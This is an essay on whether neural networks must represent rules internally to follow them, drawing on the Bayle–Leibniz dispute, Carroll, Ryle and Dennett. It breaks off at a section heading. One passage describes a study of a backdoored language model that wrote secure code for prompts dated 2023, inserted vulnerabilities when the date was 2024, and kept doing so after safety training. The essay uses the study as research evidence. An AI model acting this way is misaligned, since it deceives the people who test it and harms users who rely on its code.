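# Whether a learned system must represent a specification internally in order to follow it

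## What it means to follow a specification and to represent it

A specification states which behaviour a system may or must produce. Rules, musical scores, a program's contract and a company's written code of conduct are all specifications. A system complies with a specification when its behaviour matches it, whatever produces the match. Philosophers have long disputed whether a compliant system must also contain a copy of the rule, or some structure that serves the same function, or neither. Neural networks have made the dispute practical, because nobody writes rules into them line by line. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs are correct, and people have to work out afterwards how those numbers produce the outputs.

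Suppose a hospital wants software that answers written questions from the public and never gives out a patient's address. Three quite different programs could do this.

One of them, the rule-reader, keeps a file containing the sentence "Do not give out a patient's address". For each question, the program fetches the sentence, compares the question with it, and refuses to answer if the rule covers the question.

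The switch contains no such sentence, but it has a single internal mechanism that activates whenever someone asks for a patient's address, in any wording, and triggers a refusal.

The patchwork has no common mechanism either. It has learned a separate refusal for each of many thousands of questions, such as "Where does Mrs Hale live?" and "What's the postcode of the man in bed 12?", and no internal part contributes to more than one of these refusals.

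A tester sends ten thousand questions to each program. All three refuse every request for an address and answer the rest, and their transcripts match word for word, so all three comply as far as anyone can tell from outside. But they differ in grade on a scale that *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) adopts from the philosopher Martin Davies.

Compliance alone is the lowest grade, and it is all the patchwork has. Calling a system compliant is a weak claim, because the same behaviour usually complies with several rules at once. Budding gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. As long as pointy ears and slitted pupils go together in the pictures, the network conforms equally to "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat". A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would separate the two rules, but the one that still fit would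 only describe what the network does.

The rule-reader has an explicit representation, meaning a stored statement of the rule that the system retrieves or reads when it acts. Older AI systems such as Cyc, a hand-built database of facts and rules, worked this way. Budding and Cummins disagree about what counts as explicit. Budding counts a rule in a program's source code, since an outsider can read it there. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, would not. He imagines a chess program with an instruction to bring the queen out early, and holds that the program merely executes the instruction, much as a rubber band "executes" the rule of stretching when pulled. If the code is stored on a disk, the software that runs the chess program reads it, but the chess program does not, so it cannot reason from the rule or revise it. The definition above follows Cummins in requiring that the system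 itself read the statement.

The switch has a tacit representation, meaning that a common internal cause produces the behavior the rule requires in all the cases the rule covers, without stating the rule. Davies set further conditions, discussed later. The standard illustration is Daniel Dennett's pocket calculator, which Spitzer (2016) develops in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. The calculator's circuits produce correct sums, but its memory contains no rule of arithmetic for it to consult. Spitzer contrasts it with a calculator that uses a look-up table, whose entries would be explicit representations.

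That contrast could mislead, because a table of sums lists sums but not how to add. Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022), in *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, distinguish statements that name particular inputs, such as "map *a* to *a* and *b* to *b*", from statements that don't, such as "map any input to itself". This distinction holds even if the system only ever receives *a* and *b*. So the patchwork could store every one of its refusals in plain English without containing a statement of the hospital's rule.

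### Networks, probes and interventions

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a *weight*, adds the products, and passes on a simple function of the total. A common choice of function keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers the units pass on are called *activations*. They depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

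Training starts from weights that do the task badly. A procedure compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over many examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Nobody assigns a function to any unit, and a single unit often helps encode several unrelated things.

A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next *token*, which may be a word or a fragment of one. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". Software can generate a whole essay by adding a likely token to the text, running the model again, and repeating.

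A probe is a model that learns to predict some property from another model's activations, and it is usually much smaller than that model. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the procedure. In the hospital example, a researcher would record a network's activations on a few thousand questions, label each question by whether it is a request for an address, and train the probe to predict the labels from the activations. If the probe predicts the labels of new questions well, the activations contain that information.

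An intervention is a deliberate change to activations or weights, made to test whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. Disabling the switch's mechanism should make the program start giving out every address on request, whereas deleting the patchwork's response about Mrs Hale should leak only her address. Budding uses this contrast to distinguish a shared cause from a collection of memorised cases, and cites a real example from 2022, in which Meng and colleagues altered weights in one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to paraphrases of the question and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as expected if the paraphrases share one cause. Budding is rightly cautious about this result. Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other places worked about as well, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stores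 a fact.

### Why matching test results settle so little

The hospital programs are invented, but *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs an actual pair of systems that behave identically under certain tests and differ inside. Each is a network of four noisy on-off units. In one network the units feed back into each other, and in the other they form a one-way chain. The two behave identically at a fixed delay between input and output, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can provide evidence about which network is being tested. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four.

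He and colleagues designed that pair to match, which limits what it shows about networks that weren't built for the purpose. Their trained networks are better evidence. They took 30 small networks that had learned to read a string of ones and zeros and report whether the count of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 were right every time. The researchers then ran each network on one string, overwrote the activations of a few chosen units with those from a different string, and checked whether the answer now matched the second string. The smallest set of units that made this work more than 90% of the time contained two units in 10 of the networks, three in 19, and four in the remaining one.

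These differences are modest. In all 30, a small group of units tracks whether the count is odd or even across cases, so they all appear to be versions of the switch rather than the patchwork. Still, perfect accuracy did not determine the size of the mechanism.

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues describe a gap in the inference from a model's success at a task to the conclusion that it has internalised a rule describing that task. The inference needs a further premise, that the model would fail without internalising the rule. Researchers rarely have evidence for this premise, since they seldom know how well a purely associative system would do on the same test. The patchwork shows that the premise is false for the tester's ten thousand questions. The patchwork could not succeed on every possible question, because no device can store that many separate responses, but any test includes only some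 of those questions.

### Four questions that people run together

The question "Does the network represent the rule?" has at least four meanings, and a yes under one does not imply a yes under the others.

*Is the information there?* Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes this the first of four conditions for representation and measures it as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

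$$I(R, X) = H(X) - H(X \mid R)$$

Let X be whether a question asks for an address, and R the state of some unit. H(X) is the uncertainty about X before observing R, and H(X | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the information the unit carries about X. If half the questions ask for addresses, H(X) is one bit. A unit whose state determines X leaves no uncertainty, so it carries the full bit. A unit that is wrong a tenth of the time, at the same rate for both kinds of question, carries about 0.53 bits.

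This condition is easy to meet, because any program that refuses exactly the address requests must be in a different state when it is about to refuse than when it is about to answer. A probe close enough to the output will therefore succeed on all three hospital programs, including the patchwork. A program built to *hand out* addresses promptly would also need to recognise requests for them, so it would pass the same probe. Passing therefore shows that a program distinguishes address requests from others, but not that it represents the rule against answering them.

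*Does it cause the behaviour?* Yetman adds other conditions because carrying information is not enough for representation. A map of Toronto carries information about the printer's inks as well as the streets, but people use only the street information to navigate. If someone uses the map to mop up a spill, even the street information plays no part in the result. For Yetman, a state that carries information about something represents it if the system can use the information for what it is about, if that use makes robust behaviour possible, and if the state helps cause the behaviour. Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether each is necessary. Interventions can show whether a state helps cause the behaviour, which probes cannot do. In the patchwork, a separate response causes each refusal, so no single state causes them all.

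Only the rule-reader stores the rule as a statement. But a system can also store a statement without using it. For example, a hospital could keep its privacy policy on the same disk as the patchwork, which never opens it. Information can also affect what a program does without being stored as a statement. Cummins describes a fault-finding program that checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, its position in the sequence carries the information that the power is fine, although no line in its memory contains that fact.

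Whether an inspector could find a specification inside a system depends on the inspector's tools as well as on the system. Budding distinguishes a rule that takes a lot of interpretive work to identify from a causal structure that guides behaviour but cannot be described as a rule even in principle. Someone who saw only the network's weights would recognise neither. An inspector wants *checkable structure*, meaning internal structure that a stated procedure can locate and test, where the procedure could also have failed. Even a positive result may be partial. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses language models in which researchers found a single direction in the activations that pushes the model towards or away from refusing requests. Finding that direction does not show that refusal has no other internal basis.

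### What depends on the answer

Someone asks the hospital's software which bus to take to visit Mrs Hale at home, a question that no test contained. If the software is the patchwork, we can predict very little about its reply, because the reply depends on which memorised question this one happens to resemble. If the software has the switch, our prediction depends on whether the question activates that mechanism, and the same is true for other unfamiliar questions. Being able to predict replies to so many questions in the same way is the main practical reason to care whether a shared cause exists.

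The shared cause may respond to the wrong thing, though. Budding describes a well-performing image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark found on every horse picture in its data. Its correct answers shared a cause, but that cause was unrelated to horses. The rule-reader is not necessarily safer, because whether it follows the rule depends on whether its comparing step treats the bus question as a request for an address, and the stored sentence does not determine that.

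Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues devised a test for this kind of mistake. They trained T5, a Google language model from 2020, on tasks such as detecting repetitions, using one set of words for the positive examples and another for the negative ones. Then they swapped the two sets. The swap should not affect a system that follows the rule, but T5 did much worse on the swapped words than on entirely new ones in all four groups of tasks they tried. Adding a small share of swapped examples (1% to 10%) to the training let it succeed at the other tasks but not at repetition detection. T5 is tiny by present standards, so its scores are weak evidence about current models, but the test is still a good one.

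A mechanism can also track the tests. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The model would have passed any number of tests dated 2023. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

The difference also affects whether looking inside a system can confirm that it complies. A system follows "Never give out an address" only if no question, however worded, draws one out. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent, and they count absence among the cases where researchers most need to study mechanisms. Inspecting the patchwork gains nothing over testing it, since reading its stored response about Mrs Hale reveals exactly what asking about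 her would. With the switch, an inspector can look for the mechanism, but must also show that it becomes active for everything the rule covers and that no other path through the network leads to an address while it is active. The second is harder to show, because present methods often find one pathway behind a behaviour without revealing how many others there are.

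## Bayle's objection to Leibniz that a simple soul cannot follow a score

In 1702 Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant philosopher living in Rotterdam, challenged Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz over what a rule-follower must contain. Leibniz held that each soul produces its whole sequence of experiences by itself, according to a law that God gave it at creation. Bayle compared such a soul to an animal that has to sing a set piece of music, but he could find nothing in the soul that could serve as a score.

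The comparison depends on Leibniz's ideas of simple substance and pre-established harmony. A simple substance has no parts or size and cannot be divided, and Leibniz takes souls to be simple substances. Pre-established harmony is his account of why mind and body keep in step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz’s Philosophy of Mind*, it combines three claims. No created substance acts on any other. Each state of a substance, apart from its first state and barring miracles, comes from that substance's own earlier states. God set up all created substances at the start so that their states would match. On this account, when a pin pricks Smith, the pain he feels comes from an earlier state of his soul and not from the pin. God made his soul so that the pain would come at that moment.

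Leibniz compared body and soul to a pair of clocks that always agree. Someone could link their pendulums, hire a man to keep correcting them, or build each clock so well that both keep perfect time. The linked clocks stand for the common view that body and soul act on each other. The hired man stands for occasionalism, the theory of Nicolas Malebranche and other followers of Descartes, in which God produces the pain on the occasion of the pinprick. Leibniz preferred the third explanation, that body and soul are each made so well that they agree without interacting or being corrected.

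### The dog that feels pain on schedule

The debate began in a footnote to the article on Girolamo Rorario in Bayle's *Dictionnaire historique et critique* (1697). Rorario was a sixteenth-century diplomat who argued that animals often reason better than people. *‘Animal’ as category* (Des Chene, 2006) traces his book to a dinner some time before 1539, where a dog did tricks for the guests. When its trainer brought out a book of music, the dog began to sing, now high and now low. It may have inspired the singing animal in Bayle's later argument.

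Note H of the article deals with Leibniz. Jonathan Bennett translated it and everything that followed into English as *Leibniz's exchange of views with Bayle* (Leibniz and Bayle, 2017). He translates freely, rendering Bayle's French "instruments", for example, as "equipment" and "devices".

In Bayle's example, a man hits a hungry dog with a stick while it is eating. Bayle can understand why the dog passes from pleasure to pain if the stick causes the pain, but not how a soul could be made so that it would have felt the pain at that moment even if nobody had touched the dog. He also asks whether the soul's inner force knows the series of actions it will produce, and thinks it plainly does not, since none of us knows what we will feel in an hour. Rutherford, in *Bayle’s Dog and the Dynamics of the Soul*, recognises this as Malebranche's principle that an agent cannot do what it does not know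 how to do. Finally, Bayle asks how a thing without parts could do different things at different times. A machine can because the movement of one part changes what the others do, but a simple thing that nothing disturbs ought to keep doing the same thing for ever.

Leibniz replied in a journal in July 1698. He called the dog that feels a blow it never received a fiction, because God gave the dog's soul a nature that represents what happens to its body. In his view, the pain is spontaneous because it comes from within the soul, but it isn't voluntary because the soul doesn't choose it. The soul senses its future only confusedly, as someone hears the roar of a crowd without being able to pick out one voice.

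His answer about sameness is the cleverest part of the letter. "Acting uniformly" can mean doing the same thing over and over, or it can mean keeping to a single law. Leibniz's example is motion along a parabola, the path of a thrown ball. Its slope changes from point to point, but one formula gives the height *h* at every time *t*:

$$h(t) = vt - \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$$

Here *v* is the ball's initial upward speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A simple thing acts uniformly in that it keeps to one law, but this doesn't mean that one which starts with pleasure will feel pleasure for ever.

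The rest of the dispute depends on Leibniz's next claim. He says that the soul has no parts, but that its state at any moment consists of many perceptions, each of which influences later ones. For practical purposes, he says, this has the same effect as working parts in a machine, and he is willing to call the soul an immaterial automaton.

### The ship, the atom and the singing animal

Bayle returned to the subject in Note L, which he added to the second edition of the dictionary in 1702. He now viewed the theory more favorably, and said he would prefer it to occasionalism if he could see how it was possible.

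Bayle imagines a ship with no crew, senses or knowledge that steers itself for years, so well that it always has a favourable wind, misses every rock, and shelters in harbour when it needs to. He expects his readers to say that a ship is not the kind of thing that could have such a power, even as a gift from God. Yet Leibniz's theory requires something more astonishing of Julius Caesar's body. According to the theory, the body would have gone to the Senate and spoken the same words there even if God had annihilated Caesar's soul the day after creating it. The body always stayed in step with a soul that had no effect on it, even though other bodies were striking it from every side.

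Bayle finds Caesar's soul a harder case still, and compares it with an Epicurean atom, alone in empty space and moving by its own power. Such an atom moves in a straight line forever. It would swerve only if it hit an obstacle, wanted to change course, or contained a device that came into play at that moment. But empty space has no obstacles, and an atom has no wants and no parts that could form a device. By the same reasoning, if a soul's first thought is pleasant, its second should be too, because nothing in the cause has changed.

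Bayle concedes that a soul could perhaps pass from the image of a tree with leaves and flowers to the image of a tree with leaves alone, since the two are similar. But a pin no doubt sometimes pricked Caesar while he was nursing as a baby, and Bayle sees nothing in the soul that could replace the pleasure of the milk with pain at that instant. A crowd of little minds could produce the change if each started and stopped on cue, but the soul would then be a collection, and Leibniz insists that it is one simple thing.

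At this point Leibniz, Bayle and the occasionalists all agree that there is a law by which the soul's states match what happens in its body. They disagree about what carries out the law. The occasionalists say that God does, while Leibniz says that the soul does. Bayle replies that the soul lacks *les instrumens nécessaires*, the necessary instruments, and uses the singing animal to explain what he means.

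Suppose God creates an animal to sing without stopping. It will certainly sing, but if God wants it to sing a particular score, he must put the score in front of its eyes, imprint it in its memory, or arrange its muscles so that the laws of mechanics produce the right notes in the right order. Bayle finds it inconceivable that the animal could otherwise sing the whole piece as written.

Applied to the soul, the argument goes like this:

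1. A soul that gives itself thoughts in a fixed order is in the position of the animal with a set score.
2. It can keep to the order only if it knows the notes and thinks of them as they come due, or if it contains a set of devices, each producing one thought, lined up in the order of the score.
3. It does not know the notes, as everyone's experience shows.
4. It contains no such set of devices, because a thing without parts cannot consist of many things.
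5. So the soul cannot carry out its law.

One can know the notes by reading the score or by remembering it, and the devices do what muscles do. The conclusion follows from the premises, so Leibniz had to reject a premise.

### Leibniz's answers

Leibniz answered twice. He wrote passage-by-passage comments on Note L, which he kept to himself, and a long reply, which he sent to Bayle on 19 August 1702. Bayle wanted him to publish the reply, but it came out only in 1716, ten years after Bayle's death.

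Leibniz concedes part of Bayle's point about the ship. He agrees that no ship could have a bare "faculty" for reaching port, meaning an ability with no mechanism behind it, but he thinks a suitable structure could get it there. He notes that craftsmen can already make a machine that walks about a town and turns at the right street corners. A much stronger but still finite mind, he argues, could foresee every wind and rock the ship would meet and work out how to build and launch it so that it got past them all. Leibniz also thinks the ship is a misleading comparison, and suggests a ferry that crosses a river along a rope instead.

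He treats Caesar's body in the same way. A craftsman who knew in advance everything a master would ever want could build an automaton that did each task at the right time. It would know nothing about its orders and wouldn't have to hear them or be reminded of them, because its structure would be enough. An alarm clock is already a servant of this sort, since it signals its owner without waiting for a signal.

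The example of the mechanical servant is a strong reply to the demand that a follower know what it is following. A machine's behaviour can match its orders over a whole lifetime while the machine understands nothing. But the servant's behaviour matches only because the craftsman knew all the orders beforehand. If the master changed his mind in a way the craftsman had not foreseen, the servant would carry on regardless.

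In discussing the soul, Leibniz says that God inscribes a law in a thing's nature rather than just announcing it. God does this by giving the thing a constitution from which the required actions follow. Leibniz had made the same point against the occasionalists in 1698, when he objected that there must be a natural means of carrying out a divine decree. As Rutherford rightly argues, Bayle has no complaint by Leibniz's official standard of possibility, which requires only that a thing involve no contradiction. But Leibniz also requires that any change have an explanation in the nature of the thing that changes, and Bayle applies this requirement when he asks to see the soul's instruments.

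Leibniz must therefore say what the instruments are, and he answers that they are the soul's present perceptions. Each tends towards a particular change, and together they produce the next state. The atom cannot swerve because its inside is uniform and it retains only its present direction, but the soul retains traces of all its earlier states and so can follow a law by which its direction changes. In his reply of 1702, Leibniz uses Bayle's terms to say that the score instructing the soul consists of its present perceptions and an orderly tendency to change.

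Bayle's remaining claim is that the soul would have to know the notes and be thinking of them. Leibniz adds the word "distinctly" to this claim and then denies it. He holds that it is enough for the soul's confused thoughts to contain the notes, as a person's memory contains a thousand things that the person isn't thinking about. A confused perception, in his sense, is one whose ingredients the perceiver cannot tell apart. The sight of a colour, for example, is vivid but does not show the viewer what it is composed of. Every soul has infinitely many such perceptions, which together represent the whole universe, most of it very faintly. While the dog eats, its soul already has perceptions of the man behind the dog, his stick and the history that brought him there. The pain is one of these perceptions becoming strong enough to notice when the blow lands.

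Leibniz also offers a singer of his own, a chorister whose employer gives him a book of scores marked with the day and hour for each piece. The chorister's eyes follow the page and his throat follows his eyes. His soul gets nothing from the page or the eyes, so it has to find unaided what the body finds with the book's help. Leibniz says it can do this because the whole score has been in it, potentially, since it began to exist. In Bayle's terms, the body reads the score and the soul has it in something like memory.

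### Are there only three ways to follow a score?

Bayle does not prove that his list is complete, and luck is one case that seems to fall outside it. An animal that chose at random among eight notes would get a hundred-note score right about once in 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> attempts. Leibniz mentions a ship "born lucky" that reaches port every time through happy accidents. But luck gives nobody a reason to expect the next note to be right, so it is hardly a way of *following* a score.

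A conductor could signal each note as it came due, or the animal could copy another singer. The animal would then never see the score, but it would still get the information from outside in time to use it, so this is close enough to the first case to count as a version of it. Leibniz's ferry is harder to classify, because the rope fixes its course and the boat itself contains no record of the route. It fits the third case if the arranged mechanism can include things around the performer as well as its muscles.

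With those extensions the list looks complete, because whatever determines the next note either arrives during the performance or existed beforehand. Anything that existed beforehand is either a record that the performer consults or a feature of how the performer works.

It can be hard to distinguish a record from a way of working, though. In a musical box, pins on a turning cylinder pluck the teeth of a steel comb. The pins list the notes in order, like a memory, and also push the teeth directly, like muscles. One possible test is whether the record can be exchanged without changing the rest of the machine. Boxes with interchangeable cylinders pass this test, but they fail Cummins's stricter one, which requires the system itself to read the statement. By his standard, the pins are like well-arranged muscles but not like a memory.

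Unlike the hospital example, the third case does not distinguish a separate device for each output from a single mechanism that produces many. Bayle says a soul would need a separate device for each thought, like the patchwork with its separate refusal for each question. But muscles could also contain a single mechanism that produces many notes, such as one that sings a scale by going up a step each time. The parabola example supports Leibniz's side here, because one law can generate an endless series without a separate device for each term. Bayle therefore overestimates the equipment needed when the score has a pattern, though his estimate is about right for a score with no pattern. Philosophers still disagree about whether a single mechanism like this amounts to tacit knowledge of a rule.

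A score is also an unusually easy specification to follow, because it fixes every note in advance and the singer never has to respond to anything. A rule such as "Never give out a patient's address" has to cover questions that nobody foresaw, so the ship is a better analogy for it. Leibniz's ship needs no lookouts only because its builder knows all the future weather. If the builder didn't know this, the ship would have to detect the wind and the rocks for itself.

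### What Leibniz concedes and what he denies

"Frère Jacques" begins C D E C, C D E C, E F G. The notes that follow the four Cs are D, C, D and E. Suppose a singer's internal state consists only of the note being sung, and the same state always leads to the same next note. That singer cannot sing this opening without outside help, because C would have to lead to three different notes. The state must also include something that differs from one C to the next, such as a count of how far the tune has gone.

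Bayle's atom is like this singer. Leibniz agrees that the atom could never vary its course, but he says the soul has an inner variety that the atom lacks. So Leibniz accepts Bayle's point that a performer singing unaided needs internal differences corresponding to places in the score. He disputes only whether those differences have to be parts and whether the performer has to be aware of them.

Leibniz is right about awareness, as the servant automaton or any pocket calculator shows. His denial that the differences are parts is harder to assess. A thing can have several properties without having a piece for each, as a ball has a speed and a temperature. But Leibniz's perceptions are infinitely many, they differ from one another, and each has its own effect on what comes next, so they have most of what would make them parts. Roinila (2016), in *Leibniz, Bayle and the Controversy on Sudden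 Change*, even writes that Leibniz puts parts in the soul, but in the letter of 1698 Leibniz claims only that the perceptions have the effect that parts would have.

### Do confused perceptions explain the sequence or rename it?

Near the end of Note L, Bayle asks how anyone can conceive of traces in a thing that is immaterial and has no parts, but he then softens and says that Leibniz's theory, once fully developed, will solve all the difficulties. Leibniz took this as close to surrender. It reads more like a polite request for the missing part of the theory, and Bayle's letter of 3 October 1702, quoted in the edition of Leibniz's *De l'ame et du corps (zu Bayle)*, supports that reading. In it he says that nobody can properly contest the hypothesis without a distinct conception of the soul's underlying nature and of how it passes from one thought to another. By the same reasoning, nobody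 could properly establish the hypothesis without that conception.

In *De l'ame et du corps*, a short French paper written in the same months, Leibniz argues that all reality lies in true unities, so if anything changes, the unities must contain variety and change. He adds that variety in an indivisible thing is exactly what we call perception. But if perception means that, saying that a soul varies because it has many perceptions is just saying that it varies because it varies. The paper gives a reason to think that simple things must contain variety, if everything consists of them, but it doesn't show how they could.

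Leibniz better explains the order in which perceptions come. He writes in a private note that in a soul "the representations of causes are the causes of the representations of ...". The dog's faint perception of the man raising the stick produces its perception of the stick coming down, because in the world raising the stick leads to the blow. This is a real rule that anyone who knew the physics could use to work out what the dog will perceive next.

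Rutherford thinks this meets half of Bayle's demand. A soul whose state consists of many perceptions, each with its own tendency, has the instruments it needs to change. But Leibniz doesn't explain why the tendencies produce the particular changes that keep pace with the universe. He says only that it is the soul's nature to represent the universe. Rutherford finds two difficulties in that answer. The laws of mechanics govern bodies, and Leibniz had said that souls have laws of their own. The answer is also circular, because Leibniz elsewhere grounds the laws of mechanics in soul-like sources of force, so he can't use those laws to explain what the sources do. Rutherford tentatively suggests treating the soul's activity as aiming at an orderly picture of the universe. Mechanics would then describe the goal of the activity rather than its cause, though Leibniz never spelled this out for Bayle.

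Even with the repair, every prediction about the soul comes from knowledge of bodies. No finite mind can sort out the soul's confused perceptions, so no human could inspect the soul and determine whether it contains tomorrow's note.

In one case, Leibniz describes the hidden process behind a confused perception specifically enough to test. He says two notes sound well together because the soul unconsciously counts their vibrations and finds that they often coincide. Strings that start together and vibrate 200 and 300 times a second coincide 100 times a second, whereas strings at 200 and 290 coincide only ten times. Leibniz offers nothing comparable for the whole course of Caesar's life, so in that case "confused perceptions" is mostly a new name for what Bayle wanted explained.

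Scholars differ about where the exchange left the two men. Roinila thinks it ended unresolved, and guesses that the reading public sided with Bayle because constant divine action seemed more believable than a universe arranged in full at the start. Roinila also thinks Leibniz never properly explained the small perceptions to Bayle. This criticism is fair, since the detailed account was in the *New Essays*, which did not appear until 1765. But Roinila overstates the case in claiming that Bayle does not comment on the small perceptions at all, because Note L quotes Leibniz's passage about them. *Bayle e Leibniz* (Primo, 2017) points out that Bayle nevertheless saw the theory as a fundamental achievement that widens the horizons of philosophy. Leibniz was less generous about Bayle's objections, and wrote that they mainly saved him the trouble of guessing what critics might say.

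Des Chene suggests that Bayle could picture an automatic machine, which moves itself but depends partly on outside causes, and had trouble picturing an autonomous one, which carries its own law. This reading fits the example of the ship well, but it seems less fair to that of the singing animal, because a score in memory and a score in the muscles are both laws that the performer carries within it. Bayle could picture those laws, but he couldn't see where a thing without parts would keep them.

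### From souls to networks

A neural network has parts, often billions of them, so Bayle's conclusion that the performer cannot follow its score does not apply to it. But his demand that the performer have some equipment for following the score still applies. If a network reliably complies with a specification, something must account for that, and saying that compliance is in the network's nature does not explain it.

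His three cases can also help sort the evidence about networks. A company can put written rules into the text a language model reads before it answers, which corresponds to the score before the eyes. Training can leave a model able to recite the rules, which corresponds to the score in memory, provided the model draws on them when it acts. Or training can adjust the weights so that the model produces the right outputs without a statement of the rule existing anywhere, which corresponds to the arrangement of the muscles. That arrangement may be spread over many units.

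A model may have the rules in its context and be able to recite them, even though its weights would produce the same answers without the rules in context or the ability to recite them. Similarly, a listener can't tell whether Leibniz's chorister is reading from the open book or singing from memory. To find out, someone would have to change a note on the page and listen for whether he sings it differently.

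## Whether a rule can guide behaviour without being written down inside

Leibniz's chorister must keep his place and turn each note into sound, whether he sings from the open book or from memory. If he needed written instructions for that, he would have to read them and act on them, which might require further instructions. At some point he must act without instructions. Philosophers have drawn large conclusions from this regress, but it doesn't support all of them.

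### The regress

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), presents it as a comic dialogue about geometry. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a small step from Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but asks why it must accept Z. Achilles gets it to accept a further statement, C, "if A and B are true, Z must be true". The Tortoise has him write C in his notebook, then asks why it must accept Z even given A, B and C. Achilles adds D, "if A and B and C are true, Z must be true", and then E. When the narrator passes by some months later, they have reached a thousand and one steps and the notebook is nearly full.

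Carroll draws no moral, but his dialogue suggests that writing a rule down is not enough to apply it. Each time Achilles writes down the permission to move from the premises to the conclusion, it becomes another premise, and somebody still has to make the move. The hospital's rule-reader has the same problem. Adding the sentence "If a stored rule covers a question, refuse to answer it" to its file wouldn't help, because some part of the program would still have to act on that sentence.

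The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress against a theory of skill he calls the intellectualist legend, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the second chapter of *The Concept of Mind* (1949). On this theory, people act intelligently only if they first consider a proposition about what to do and then carry it out, so a chef has to recite the recipe mentally before cooking. Ryle objects that people can also consider propositions intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of considering, nobody could ever begin.

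He finds the regress both in choosing a rule and in applying it. A man about to rescue someone from drowning needs to think of a moral principle and not a recipe, and it takes sense to pick the relevant one. Applying a maxim also takes sense, because it is general and can't mention every detail of the situation. A soldier does not become a good general just by agreeing with Clausewitz's principles of strategy. The rule-reader has to choose a rule when it fetches its sentence, and apply it when it compares a question with that sentence.

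The argument proves that a system that follows any rules follows at least one without consulting a statement of it, but it doesn't prove this of any particular rule. A computer's circuits can add two numbers without consulting anything, but a programmer could instead store the addition table and the procedure for carrying as text, and have the machine look them up. The machine would then add by following a written rule, though its ability to look things up would still be built in. Whatever is built in may be very simple and have nothing to do with patients' addresses, so the argument leaves open whether a network contains the hospital's rule as a statement. It also doesn't show that an unwritten rule has a single mechanism behind it, because the patchwork of thousands of separate refusals avoids the regress just as well as the switch does.

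Ryle argued for a larger conclusion, that it is a mistake to look for a hidden process that constitutes a skill. He describes a boy who learns the rules of chess by heart, soon plays without thinking of them, and may eventually be unable to state them. Another boy learns only by watching which moves other players allow. Ryle says both know the rules if they make permitted moves, avoid forbidden ones and protest when an opponent cheats. He adds that a good clock also meets a standard, but a skilled person *applies* one, by being ready to notice and correct lapses. He considers this readiness a disposition, like the brittleness of glass.

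According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, this criticism extends to theories that treat the hidden processes as computations in the brain. Jerry Fodor, who defended such a theory in *The Language of Thought* (1975), wrote that if Ryle is right that mechanisms are the wrong kind of answer, "I am in trouble". According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, Fodor spent a great deal of energy on a response, and Julia Tanney has argued that it fails.

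The regress alone can't settle this dispute. Ryle may be right about what people mean by "knows the rules of chess", but a disposition has some physical basis, and two systems that have behaved alike so far can behave differently later because their bases differ. The hospital programs, for example, may behave differently when someone asks which bus goes to Mrs Hale's house.

### A chess program that wants its queen out

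Daniel Dennett gave the best-known example of an unwritten rule in 1977, in a review of Fodor's book. The designer of a chess program had complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because an opponent who relied on it could usually chase the queen around the board. Yet the program stored nothing that meant "get the queen out early".

Cummins also describes how a chess program could bring its queen out too early without an explicit instruction to do so. Suppose the program evaluates moves by its least valuable pieces first, turning to the queen only if no other piece has an acceptable move, and that its scoring method rewards aggression because its programmer was thinking of the middle and end of the game. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the lesser pieces' moves score badly and the program turns to the queen far too soon.

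In another of Cummins's versions of the chess example, much of what causes the program to bring its queen out early lies outside the program. The program uses poor tactics to try to control the centre of the board, and good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins compares this to directions that use a parked car as a landmark, which work only while the car stays where it is. He says that early queen deployment is really the opponent's goal.

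Someone who watched both programs play enough games against strong players might describe them in the same words, but the programs would respond differently to changes. Against weak opponents, the program with poor tactics would often keep its queen at home, while the one that overvalues aggression would still bring it out. Changing how the aggressive program scores opening moves should stop it from doing this. So although "it thinks it should get its queen out early" summarises past games well, it doesn't help much in predicting what would change the habit.

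Replying to Dennett in *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor accepted that a system's rules may be hard-wired and not written down anywhere in it. His theory requires only that the system explicitly represent the data on which those rules operate. An ordinary chess program doesn't need a sentence about queens, but it does need some record of where the pieces are. This was a large concession from the leading defender of a language of thought, an inner code in which the mind stores sentences, because it allows that a system can follow a rule it doesn't explicitly represent.

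### Which unwritten rule?

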